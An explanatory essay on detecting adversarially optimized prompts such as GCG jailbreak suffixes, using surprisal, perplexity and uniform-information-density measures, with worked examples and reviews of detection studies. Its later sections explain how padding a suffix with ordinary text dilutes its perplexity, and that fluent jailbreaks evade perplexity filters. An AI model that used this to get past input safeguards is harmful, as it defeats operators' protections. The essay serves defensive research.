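# Information density as evidence that text was optimized against a language model

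## Surprisal, perplexity and text found by search

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. People usually write its inputs themselves, but software can also produce an optimized input by trying changes to a string and keeping those that make a chosen output more likely. Security researchers worry most about the adversarial suffix, an optimized string that an attacker appends to a request so that the model answers it instead of refusing.

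Many of these strings look like gibberish, which suggested detecting them with a language model, since it can measure how improbable each piece of a text is given what came before. Linguists have a hypothesis, uniform information density (UID), that people spread information fairly evenly through what they say. A search for a target output doesn't enforce this evenness. Testing whether evenness can help identify text found by search requires a few precisely defined quantities.

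### Tokens, surprisal and entropy

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

At each position the model takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the context "so long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it had:

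surprisal(xₜ) = −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit, so a token with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of ten bits. After "so long and thanks for", the surprisal of "all" is 1.18 bits and that of "that" is 3.64 bits. The measure goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) points out that it is only one way to measure information content.

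Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of successive tokens' probabilities into a sum of surprisals. The surprisal of a three-token word, for example, is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. However, *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) warns that the choice of how to map tokens to words can change the estimates. Detectors mostly avoid this problem by scoring tokens instead of words.

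Entropy is the average surprisal at a position before anyone has seen the next token. The average weights each possible token v by its probability:

entropy = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) · log₂ p(v | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the four candidates above were the whole vocabulary, the entropy after "so long and thanks for" would be 1.75 bits, regardless of which one came next. Entropy measures how uncertain the model was before the next token appeared, while surprisal measures how improbable that token was. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation and a bizarre word appears instead, entropy is low and surprisal is high. Average entropy and average surprisal converge over a long random sample from the model itself, but they can differ in text from any other source. Some detectors use surprisal, while others, such as the one in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts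 via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026), use entropy.

### One sentence worked through

In this example, each word of "She put the kettle on" is one token, and the probabilities below are invented for two imaginary models. Model A was trained on general text, and model B on many recipes and household manuals. The first word has nothing before it, so software commonly inserts a start-of-text marker and conditions the word's probability on that.

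| Token | Probability, model A | Surprisal, model A | Probability, model B | Surprisal, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 1/16 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| put | 1/64 | 6 bits | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| kettle | 1/128 | 7 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| on | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| **Mean** | | **4 bits** | | **3 bits** |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal:

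perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal in bits) = e^(mean surprisal in nats)

Under model A, the surprisals of the five tokens sum to 20 bits, so the mean is 4 bits per token and the perplexity is 2⁴ = 16. On average, model A predicted the sentence as well as if there had been 16 equally likely tokens at every step.

The sequence 4, 6, 1, 7, 2 is the sentence's surprisal profile under model A. Perplexity depends only on the mean, so any reordering of those five numbers gives 16 again, as does a flat run of fours. A single improbable token also changes perplexity less in a longer text. Replacing "on" with an absurd token that model A rates at 17 bits raises the mean to 7 and the perplexity to 128. In a text of a hundred tokens, where the other ninety-nine average 4 bits, the same token raises the perplexity only from 16 to about 17.5. For this reason, some detectors use windowed perplexity, which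 scores short stretches of a text and takes the highest score.

### The scoring model

Model B gives the same sentence a perplexity of 8, and its profile peaks at "put", while model A's peaks at "kettle". Neither profile is the correct one. *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (2024) formally defines surprisal using the true distribution over words in context, but notes that nobody has access to that distribution, so a language model has to be used instead. A surprisal value therefore depends on both the text and the scoring model, which is the model whose probabilities are used to calculate it.

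Perplexity on the same text can differ greatly between models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, trained three simple models on 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the newspaper. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Perplexity fell to 170 for a model that also used the previous word, and to 109 for one that used the previous two. They add that perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary, which models from different families usually do not.

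Even with the model and text fixed, perplexity depends on how much context each token gets. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores one set of Wikipedia articles with a version of GPT-2 that accepts up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Splitting the text into separate blocks of that size gives a perplexity of 19.44, because tokens near the start of each block have almost no context. Overlapping the blocks so that each token has at least 512 tokens of context, wherever the text allows, lowers the perplexity to 16.44. An alarm threshold is therefore meaningful only for a specified model, tokenization and amount of context.

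The scoring model can be different from the model under attack. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated suffixes against Vicuna-7B and computed their perplexities with GPT-2, an older and smaller model. This helps defenders who lack access to the target's probabilities, since some commercial services return only text. However, the score also reflects gaps in the scoring model's knowledge, so text in a language that was scarce in its training data can have high surprisal throughout even if nobody optimized it.

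### What it means to optimize text against a model

Optimizing a text means choosing it by a score that measures its effect on a model. The purpose doesn't have to be an attack. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) studied prompts used only to retrieve facts, such as the continent a place belongs to. An automatic search with a fixed length of five tokens produced strings like "sequelsStationrough", which worked better than the natural wording "belongs to the continent of". Across two dozen kinds of fact, OPT-1.3b, a small open model, answered correctly 46.1% of the time with the machine-made prompts and 28.8% with the human ones.

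Perplexity averaged about 30,300 for the machine-made prompts (roughly 15 bits per token) and 400 for the human ones (a little under 9). The machine-made figure is close to the 50,265 that a model would score on any text if it rated every entry in OPT's 50,265-entry vocabulary equally likely. However, the prompts were very short, the models were small ones from 2022, and the search did not reward readable text.

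Not every token in a string found by search affects the output much. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) examined machine-made prompts for six models and found that the last token was often intelligible and had a strong effect on the output. Human experts who looked at the prompts afterwards could reliably pick out the most influential tokens. The researchers could also delete a small but consistent share of the earlier tokens. These were probably there only because the search had a fixed number of slots to fill, so some of the prompts' strangeness may come from filler.

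Methods of search differ in where their candidates come from, and for detection that difference probably matters more than the purpose of the search.

Token search changes individual tokens and scores the result by its effect on the model. The best-known example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for producing adversarial suffixes. It builds on the algorithm that Kervadec and colleagues used for their fact-retrieval prompts. A search that scores only the effect on the model can produce strings that no person would write. Some later searches also reward readability, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues include one in their tests because its output can match ordinary prompts in overall perplexity.

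In another family of methods, a second language model, sometimes trained for the purpose, writes the candidates, and the target's response determines which ones count as successes. The candidates are already fluent because a language model wrote them.

Selection is the mildest form of optimization. Software draws many ordinary samples from a model and keeps the one that scores best, unchanged. Unlike a token search, selection can leave only a limited amount of evidence. Keeping the best of 100 samples makes any particular text at most 100 times more likely to appear than under plain sampling. Even an observer who knew every probability exactly would therefore get less than seven bits of evidence for selection from the whole text, however long it is.

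"Optimized text" describes how a text was produced, and it covers strings with very different statistics. A detector that catches GCG suffixes may therefore miss text optimized by other methods.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose that a detector examines 100 optimized texts and 100 benign ones, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 80 | 20 |
| Benign | 10 | 90 |

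Recall is the share of optimized texts that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are optimized: 80 of 90, or 0.89. The false positive rate is the share of benign texts that the detector flags, 10 of 100, or 0.10. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.84. F1 does not count the 90 benign texts that the detector correctly left unflagged, and it weights precision and recall equally. Alon and Kamfonas used F2, a variant that gives recall more weight, because they considered missing an attack worse than rejecting a harmless prompt.

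A detector's precision and F1 depend on the proportion of optimized texts in the traffic, but its recall and false positive rate do not. With 100 optimized texts among 10,000 benign ones, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate raises 80 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.07 and its F1 is 0.14. Published tests often use equal numbers of optimized and benign texts, so their precision and F1 figures are a poor guide to performance on a service where attacks are rare.

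All these measures depend on a threshold, a score above which the detector raises an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a random optimized text scores higher than a random benign text. If three optimized texts score 9, 7 and 4 and three benign texts score 8, 3 and 2, the optimized text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.78. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a busy service would need.

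Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a matched-perplexity benchmark by choosing benign prompts whose perplexities followed the same distribution as those of the more fluent optimized prompts. To check the design, they measured the AUROC of overall perplexity, which was between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models they tried, about the level of chance. The sampling guaranteed that result, so it doesn't show how well perplexity would work on ordinary traffic. But any detector that still works on such a set must use information that the average discards. It remains to be asked whether search leaves a mark in the surprisal profile that human writing lacks.

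## What uniform information density research says about human language

A detector that flags uneven surprisal relies on human writing being fairly even. The main reason to expect this is the uniform information density hypothesis, which psycholinguists developed to explain why speakers choose one wording over another. There is decent evidence that it explains those choices, but much weaker evidence that it describes whole texts.

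### From a steady flow to a choice of words

August Fenk and Gertraud Fenk explored the idea before it was called uniform information density, in a 1980 German paper on whether constancy in short-term memory goes together with a constant flow of information in language. In *Word Classes and Word Order*, Fenk and Fenk-Oczlon (2006) applied the idea to word order. They argued that the start of a sentence carries a lot of information whichever word is there, so a steady flow requires common, uninformative words in that position. In 100 sentences by ten German authors, function words such as articles and prepositions outnumbered content words in the first quarter of the sentence by an average of 3.36 to 2.74. In the last quarter, content words outnumbered function words by 3.46 to 2.67. They also mentioned a more mundane reason for this pattern, which is that function words often refer back to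 the previous sentence, and writers tend to put old information before new.

In 2002 Genzel and Charniak, in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, made a claim about whole texts. The most efficient way to send information through a noisy channel is at a constant rate. If people write efficiently, then the entropy of the next word, given everything before it, should on average be the same in the tenth sentence as in the first. Genzel and Charniak could not measure this directly, because the language models of the time made poor use of earlier sentences. They could estimate a word's entropy given only the sentence it stands in, and used this relation:

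entropy given the full context = entropy given the sentence alone − information from earlier sentences

As a text goes on, each word has more sentences before it, so those sentences should supply more information about it. If a word's entropy given all the preceding text stays constant, its entropy given only the earlier words in its own sentence has to rise. It rose in newspaper text under three different estimation methods. The main exception was in one of the three tests, where second sentences were unusually predictable, and 1.5% of them began with "the terms were not disclosed".

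This evidence is indirect, because entropy given the sentence alone would also rise if full-context entropy fell slowly, as long as the information from earlier sentences grew faster than that entropy fell. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (Verma, Tomlin and Klein, 2023) tested for a constant rate with neural language models, which can take earlier sentences into account. It found no clear evidence of one across a range of datasets, model sizes and languages.

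Other researchers had meanwhile turned to choices within a sentence. English speakers can ask "How big is the family that you cook for?" or leave out "that". Without it, the word "you" has to do two jobs, since it reveals that a relative clause has begun and also gives the clause's first word:

surprisal of "you" = surprisal of a relative clause starting here + surprisal of "you" given that one has started

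If the start of the clause conveys 4 bits of information and "you" adds another 2, then "you" has to convey all 6 bits when "that" is left out. When "that" is included, it conveys roughly 4 of them.

In *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction* (2007), Levy and Jaeger tested whether speakers use the optional "that" to spread information more evenly, a principle they called uniform information density. They took 3,452 relative clauses from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations, and estimated how surprising each clause's first word would be without "that", using a model trained on text from which they had deleted every optional "that". Speakers said "that" more often where the next word would otherwise have been surprising. A second analysis, which used the predictability of the clause itself, found the same tendency after controlling for speech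 rate, disfluency, clause length and other known influences.

### Why an even spread would be cheapest

Levy and Jaeger gave two reasons why evenness might pay. One is the noisy channel: a speaker who stays close to the channel's capacity communicates as fast as possible without losing much of the message. The other concerns the effort of understanding, and here the prediction follows from a short calculation. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis*, write the effort of processing an utterance as

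effort = Σ sₙᵏ + c · N

where sₙ is the surprisal of the nth word, N is the number of words, c is a fixed cost per word and k is an exponent above 1. Suppose that a speaker has 8 bits to convey in two words, and that k is 2. Splitting them 4 and 4 costs 16 + 16 = 32, while splitting them 7 and 1 costs 49 + 1 = 50. The cost per word adds 2c to both totals and makes no difference to the comparison.

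For any number of words and any k above 1, an even split gives the lowest sum of surprisals raised to the power k. Raising to such a power is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is at least the power of the average, with equality only when all the surprisals are equal. When k is exactly 1, both splits have a sum of 8, and the speaker has no reason to prefer either. When k is below 1, the uneven split has the lower sum. At k = 0.5, for example, it is about 3.65, compared with 4 for the even split.

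The cost per word keeps utterances from growing without limit, since otherwise it would always pay to spread the same information over more words. If a message of S bits has an even spread, the effort is Sᵏ/Nᵏ⁻¹ + cN. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of words, and dividing S by that number gives the best rate:

bits per word = (c / (k − 1))^(1/k)

With k = 2 and c = 16, the best rate is 4 bits per word. A 32-bit message takes 256 units of effort in eight words, against 320 in either four or sixteen. The formula for the best rate doesn't include the size of the message, so the rate is the same for long and short messages, apart from rounding to whole words. On this account, people should stay close to one particular rate as well as avoid peaks and troughs.

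All of this requires k to be greater than 1. Levy and Jaeger thought this was a natural assumption given limited cognitive resources, but they acknowledged in a footnote that it still needed empirical work.

### Ways to measure evenness

Researchers have used several measures of evenness, and they can disagree about the same text. Meister and colleagues compared the following, all of which go up as a text gets less even:

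- The super-linear average is (1/N) Σ sₙᵏ with k above 1, so a high surprisal counts more than proportionally.
- Variance around a mean is (1/N) Σ (sₙ − μ)², where μ can be the sentence's own mean surprisal or the mean for the whole language.
- Local variance is (1/(N − 1)) Σ (sₙ − sₙ₋₁)², which compares each unit with the one before it.
- The maximum is the highest single surprisal in the sentence.

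The table applies them to three invented strings of eight tokens. Each string averages 4 bits per token, and the language as a whole is assumed to average 5.

| Measure | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 1 1 1 1 7 7 7 7 | 1 7 1 7 1 7 1 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Super-linear average, k = 2 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| Variance around the string's own mean | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Variance around the language's mean | 1 | 10 | 10 |
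| Local variance | 0 | 5.1 | 36 |
| Maximum | 4 | 7 | 7 |

All of these strings have the same perplexity. Only local variance differs between the string with one step and the alternating string, because it is the only measure here that depends on token order. With k = 2, the super-linear average equals the variance around the string's own mean plus the square of that mean (25 = 9 + 16). Those two measures therefore always give the same ranking among texts of equal perplexity.

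The choice of mean matters more than the table suggests. Variance around the language's mean equals variance around the string's own mean plus the squared distance between the two means. A string that stays at 15 bits throughout is perfectly even, with zero variance around its own mean, but its variance around the language's mean is 100.

### Evidence from readers and judges

Meister and colleagues asked which of these measures best predicts how people respond to English sentences. They used four sets of reading times, two from software that timed each word as people read at their own pace (Natural Stories and Brown) and two from eye tracking (Provo and Dundee). The number of readers ranged from 10 for Dundee to 181 for Natural Stories.

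They also used two sets of acceptability judgments. CoLA contains 10,657 example sentences from the linguistics literature, which experts labelled as acceptable or not. The BNC set contains 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus. The set's makers machine-translated these into another language and back, then had crowd workers rate the results.

Surprisals came from GPT-2, two other neural models and a simple model that looked only at short runs of words. For each measure, Meister and colleagues fitted one regression with the measure and one without it, and compared how well the two predicted data points left out of the fitting. These are the gains in fit with surprisals from GPT-2, where a larger number is better and only numbers in the same column are comparable:

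| Measure | Dundee | Brown | Provo | Natural Stories | CoLA | BNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum of surprisals (k = 1) | 4.93 | 2.38 | 3.07 | 1.58 | 5.28 | 13.89 |
| Super-linear, k = 1.25 | 4.93 | 2.39 | 3.24 | 1.55 | 5.92 | 14.35 |
| Super-linear, k = 1.5 | 4.74 | 2.34 | 3.25 | 1.50 | 6.18 | 14.22 |
| Variance, language mean | 2.37 | 1.37 | 2.46 | 0.73 | 5.64 | 11.26 |
| Variance, sentence mean | 2.01 | 1.16 | 2.59 | 0.80 | 1.86 | 7.56 |
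| Local variance | 1.93 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 4.88 |
| Maximum | 1.74 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 5.00 |

The acceptability judgments favour UID. An exponent above 1 predicted them significantly better than an exponent of 1 under every model except the simple one. On reading times, the same test never ruled out an exponent of 1. Even for acceptability, the improvement was a modest 17% on CoLA and 3% on BNC at the best exponents in the table. An exponent of 1.25 also penalizes unevenness only mildly, giving the flat string in the earlier example an average of 5.66 and the two uneven strings 6.19, a difference of less than 10%.

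Variance around the language's mean predicted acceptability better than variance around the sentence's own mean on both datasets, by a wide margin on CoLA. The two measures were close at predicting reading times for whole sentences, and each did better on two collections. Meister and colleagues then predicted reading times word by word, comparing each word's surprisal with the average over the last few words, the sentence, the document or the language. Wider averages worked better, which led them to suggest that the pressure is towards a single rate for the language. This agrees with the derivation above, but they tested only English and some Dutch and regard the evidence as preliminary.

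Any advantage that variance around the language's mean has over variance around the sentence's own mean must come from the term for overall level, which a perplexity filter already measures. The result is therefore less encouraging for a detector than it sounds. The plain sum of surprisals, which ignores how they are spread, beat every variance measure on five of the six datasets. Local variance, the only measure that depends on order, ranked near the bottom throughout.

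The acceptability result may also have a simpler explanation, which is that people dislike mistakes and mistakes are surprising. CoLA's creators say its unacceptable sentences mostly resemble acceptable ones and go wrong for one identifiable reason. A word that breaks a grammatical rule is usually improbable, so it creates a spike in the profile, and an exponent above 1 gives spikes extra weight. The rejected BNC sentences presumably contain translation errors, which would have a similar effect. If this explanation is right, the result would not show that people prefer an even flow, though it would still be of some use to a detector because it concerns damaged text.

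The reading evidence for an exponent above 1 has since weakened. In *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?*, Jon (2024) obtained similar results to Meister and colleagues under the same conditions, but the outcome was very sensitive to the dataset, language model, filtering and evaluation method. Jon also reports that the most extensive study so far, by Shain and colleagues (2024), found strong evidence that reading effort rises linearly with surprisal, and regards the super-linear effect on reading times as refuted. Shain's team included researchers who had worked on the 2021 paper. If effort is linear, 4 + 4 bits and 7 + 1 bits take a reader the same effort, so the argument from effort gives no reason to spread information evenly. The noisy-channel argument and the evidence from what speakers do are unaffected, because they do not depend on k.

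### Evidence from speakers' choices

The standard definition of UID, from Jaeger's *Redundancy and reduction* (2010), is that when grammar allows several ways to express a message, speakers prefer the one that spreads its information more uniformly, other things being equal. Jaeger states that the hypothesis does not predict the same amount of information in every word.

The test was again the optional "that", this time in sentences such as "My boss thinks (that) I'm absolutely crazy". Of 6,716 such clauses by 346 speakers in the Switchboard conversations, 17.5% had "that". Jaeger measured how surprising a clause was after each verb. In this corpus, a clause follows "guess" 62.3% of the time, so its arrival carries about 0.7 bits, and speakers included "that" in only 1% of cases. A clause follows "worry" 3.2% of the time, so its arrival carries about 5 bits, and speakers included "that" in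 75% of cases.

Information density improved the statistical model's fit more than any other predictor, including measures of fluency, clause length and ambiguity (χ² = 263.0). But Jaeger's estimate of information depended only on the verb, so any other difference between verbs could have produced the same pattern. When Jaeger gave each verb its own baseline rate of "that", the contribution of information density fell to 7.1, which was still significant. Although 263.0 probably overstates the effect, 7.1 probably understates it, because the baselines also absorb any influence of information density on how people use each verb.

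The main rival explanation is the availability account, which Ferreira and Dell proposed in 2000. It holds that speakers say "that" to gain time when the next words are not ready. Jaeger's data also support this account, since a pause before the clause roughly tripled the odds of "that". The two accounts are hard to separate in English because unpredictable words are often also slow to come to mind.

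Mandarin classifiers offer a better test. A classifier stands between a number and a noun, and speakers can often choose between a specific classifier, which narrows down the noun, and a general one. UID implies that speakers will tend to use the specific classifier before a surprising noun, because it makes the noun easier to predict. Availability implies that they will tend to use the general one, because they can say it before settling on the noun. Meister and colleagues cite two papers by Zhan and Levy (2018, 2019) as exceptions to the evidence for UID. The 2019 paper reports that availability predicts speakers' real-time choices of classifier.

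### Peaks in ordinary text

Speakers can prefer the more even of two wordings and still produce very uneven text, because grammar and subject matter determine most of the words. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2025) reports that surprisal drops before sentence and paragraph boundaries and jumps after them in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese documents. In German, mean surprisal rose from 1.07 for the last token before a sentence boundary to 7.06 for the first token after it, and from 1.47 to 7.75 across paragraph boundaries. One likely reason is that a new sentence or paragraph often introduces a person or topic that is hard to predict from the earlier text.

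Tsipidi and colleagues also tested whether surprisal rises and falls at regular intervals. They fitted sine waves to the surprisal profiles, scaling the waves to the length of each paragraph, sentence or elementary discourse unit (a stretch of text about the size of a clause). Waves scaled to the clause-sized units gave the best predictions in every language except Spanish. The gains were modest. In German, where they were among the largest, the mean squared error fell 9%, from 12.43 to 11.31, so most of the token-to-token variation did not follow these waves.

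They present this periodic structure as a refinement of UID, since surprisal can rise and fall regularly while staying near a stable average. They also note that UID explains less over longer stretches of text. The jumps at boundaries complicate change-point detection, which tests for where a sequence starts to behave differently, because it must not flag the sharp rise in surprisal at the start of nearly every sentence.

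How even a text looks also depends on how much of its context the scoring model is given. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) compares surprisals with and without the picture that a text describes. Without the picture, the five words of the caption "A polar bear is swimming" have surprisals of 10.34, 7.87, 0.08, 0.98 and 2.95, so the standard deviation (4.46) is about as large as the mean (4.44). With the picture, the surprisal of "polar" drops from 7.87 to 0.49 and the mean falls to 2.55, while the standard deviation stays almost the same.

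The study covers captions in 30 languages and illustrated stories in 13. Adding the picture lowered the average variance of captions in every language but Telugu. In the stories, the preceding text lowered variance more than the picture did, and the two together lowered it most, especially at the start of sentences and paragraphs.

The study concludes that language is more uniform when the model is given context, but for captions this depends on the measure. Variance tends to shrink when surprisals are lower overall. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects for this, and that ratio rose with context for captions in all 30 languages, though the study suggests it may be a poor measure of uniformity in short captions. In the stories, the ratio mostly held steady or fell.

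People often write with context that a detector lacks, such as a screenshot or an earlier conversation. Even if they spread information evenly for a reader who shares that context, it can come out uneven when a model measures it from the text alone.

### From a tendency to a detection rule

UID is a claim about choices between wordings of the same message, but a detector measures only the chosen wording. Suppose one person can phrase a technical question with a variance of 30 or 20 and picks the 20, while another can phrase a simple question with a variance of 8 or 5 and picks the 8. Only the first person's choice fits UID, but a detector that flags variances above 10 would flag that person's question and pass the other.

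Getting from the hypothesis to a rule for flagging text takes several further assumptions:

- Human texts have to fall within a common range of evenness, despite differences in subject, writer and language. Jon gives two English sentences as an illustration. One is about a woman who relaxes after work with a novel and a cup of tea. The other is about a London festival with food stands, windsurfing and the unveiling of a yeti statue, and it has a visibly less even profile under GPT-2. Nothing is wrong with it.
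- The tendency has to be strong enough to show in a single text. Jaeger drew on thousands of clauses to establish a preference about one optional word. A prompt may contain one such choice or none.
- The scoring model's expectations have to resemble those of the reader whom the writer had in mind, and it needs much the same context.
- Evenness has to carry over to tokens. Most UID research concerns words, or information per unit of time in speech, where a speaker can slow down for a difficult word. A rare surname might count as one word of 13 bits but as three tokens of 12, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, so the split into tokens adds a spike and a trough of its own.
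- The detector's measure has to be one on which people really are even. The best support is for closeness to a language-wide rate, which overlaps with perplexity. Someone who wants to catch what perplexity misses needs variance around a text's own mean, or a measure that depends on order, and these did worse at predicting how people respond to sentences.
- Search has to produce uneven text. UID is about people, and a search that does not reward evenness does not necessarily produce unevenness.

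The last assumption can fail. The machine-made prompts that Kervadec and colleagues studied averaged roughly 15 bits per token. If each token in such a prompt is about as unexpected as the next, the prompt's information density is high but uniform, and it varies less around its own average than that of the caption about the polar bear.

The unevenness may appear only where a string of this kind follows ordinary writing. Eight tokens at 4 bits followed by eight at 15 have a variance of about 30, although the information per token is constant within each half. A detector could pick up that step, and its success would not depend on a human preference for evenness.

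The doubts about UID therefore do not count against detection either. A detector works if optimized and benign texts have measurably different profiles, even if grammar or habit shaped the benign profiles. Only surprisal measurements on optimized strings can show whether the profiles differ.

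## The case that search leaves a trace

If a search for an adversarial suffix scores candidates only by the model's response, it has no penalty for replacing a common word with a stray fragment of code. Most possible strings are gibberish, and a language model gives them very little probability because it assigns most of its probability to the small share that reads like text. Such a search should therefore end up with an improbable string, unless the strings that work happen to be readable.

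This argument requires only that the text the search finds differ in surprisal from ordinary writing. A short proof shows how large that difference must be in the extreme case.

### A floor for random tokens

A search could be so indifferent to wording that its tokens are effectively random. If software draws each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of V entries, and a language model with the same vocabulary scores the result, the expected surprisal is at least log V per token, however good the model is.

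To prove this, take any position and call the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens q₁ to q_V. They add up to 1. Each token has a 1/V chance of coming up, so the expected surprisal is the plain average of the values −log qᵥ. Because −log is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

(1/V) Σ −log qᵥ ≥ −log((1/V) Σ qᵥ) = −log(1/V) = log V

The inequality holds at every position, whatever tokens came before, so it also holds for the mean over a whole string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the floor is 14.97 bits per token, equivalent to a perplexity of 32,000. Text with a perplexity of 30 averages 4.9 bits per token.

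The expected surprisal of a random token is exactly log V only if the model rates every token equally likely, and confident predictions raise it. If a model puts 90% of its probability on 100 plausible tokens and spreads the rest evenly over the other 31,900, a random token has an expected surprisal of 18.2 bits.

A single random string can fall below the floor by luck, but rarely far below it. To fall at least t bits below the floor in total, a string of n tokens must have a probability of 2ᵗ/Vⁿ or more. The model's probabilities for all Vⁿ such strings add up to 1, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of them can be that probable. Among strings of 20 tokens from a 32,000-token vocabulary, fewer than one in a million averages 13.9 bits per token or less.

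Real optimized strings are less extreme than this. Even the fact-retrieval prompts that Kervadec and colleagues studied were somewhat below the floor for OPT's vocabulary. One reason may be where the search starts. By default, GCG starts with a row of 20 exclamation marks, which are easy to predict after the first few, and some of them can remain in the final string.

Search may also leave a trace because the tokens that elicit a target text are often related to it. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024) used GCG to find prompts that make models reproduce chosen sentences word for word. The prompt for a sentence about a genus of worms contained "family" and "genus", and the one for a title beginning "Pet of the Day" contained "Pet of". The paper reports that these prompts have high perplexity but lower entropy than strings of random tokens.

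*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also separates optimized strings from random ones, but without using surprisal. The experiment appended 20-token suffixes to 49 prompts and raised an alarm when two safety classifiers disagreed strongly about the result. The alarm went off for 37 of the GCG suffixes and 6 of the random ones. A surprisal detector would also flag random text, because random tokens should score at least as high as optimized ones. It detects improbable text, which is a by-product of a search that did nothing to keep the text probable.

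### Perplexity over whole prompts

In 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues published GCG, Alon and Kamfonas measured the gap in practice. They used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests, then used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each whole prompt, including both request and suffix. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. A small group scored below 18, but Alon and Kamfonas disregarded these because they still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts from and had not got past the target model's refusals. All the others scored above 200.

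For comparison, they collected about 175,000 benign prompts from seven datasets. These included questions about Wikipedia passages, requests to search Python code, and 6,994 messages that people sent to GPT-4. Two thirds of the prompts came from a single set of training instructions.

Most benign prompts in proper English scored low, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high scorers were typically single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, especially if they contained non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. For some one-word messages, such as "continue" and "389", the software could not compute a perplexity. According to Alshaalan and Rodrigues, harmless technical documentation and specialist jargon can also score high.

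Length helped to separate the two groups. An attack of this kind consists of a complete request plus a long suffix, whereas many of the strangest benign prompts were only a few tokens long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on two numbers, perplexity and length in tokens, and compared it with simple thresholds on perplexity:

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without human-written attacks |
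|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 working machine-made prompts in the test set. With those counts, an F2 of 94.2% implies only one or two false alarms among the roughly 26,000 benign test prompts. The result is impressive, but the attacks all came from one algorithm at its default settings, and the benign prompts came from public datasets that may not resemble a real service's traffic. Alon and Kamfonas wanted data closer to the full range of real conversations.

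The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which are prompts that people compose to talk a model out of refusing. Their perplexities were like those of any other text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that a perplexity filter also missed every fluent jailbreak, flagging none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful attacks. Failure on human-written text doesn't count against the claim that search leaves a trace, because no search produced that text. Fluent text produced by a search is a more serious problem for the claim.

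### How ordinary text dilutes a suffix

A long prompt can hide a whole suffix from a perplexity filter, just as it can hide a single improbable token. Suppose that ordinary tokens have a perplexity of r, suffix tokens have a perplexity of s, and the suffix makes up a share w of the text. Averaging the surprisals and taking the exponential gives

perplexity of the whole = r^(1 − w) · s^w

With 20 ordinary tokens at a perplexity of 30 and 20 suffix tokens at 30,000, the whole comes to about 950. If the same suffix follows 420 ordinary tokens, the perplexity is about 41, which is hardly different from that of the ordinary text alone:

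| Ordinary tokens | Suffix tokens | Perplexity of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 949 |
| 60 | 20 | 169 |
| 180 | 20 | 60 |
| 420 | 20 | 41 |

The same arithmetic explains a pattern in Alon and Kamfonas's data. Longer machine-made attacks had lower perplexity, so the points formed a downward-sloping band when plotted on logarithmic axes. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated their measurements with GPT-2. It came within 0.2% of their figures on the same human-written jailbreaks and found the same band using different GCG prompts for the machine-made attacks.

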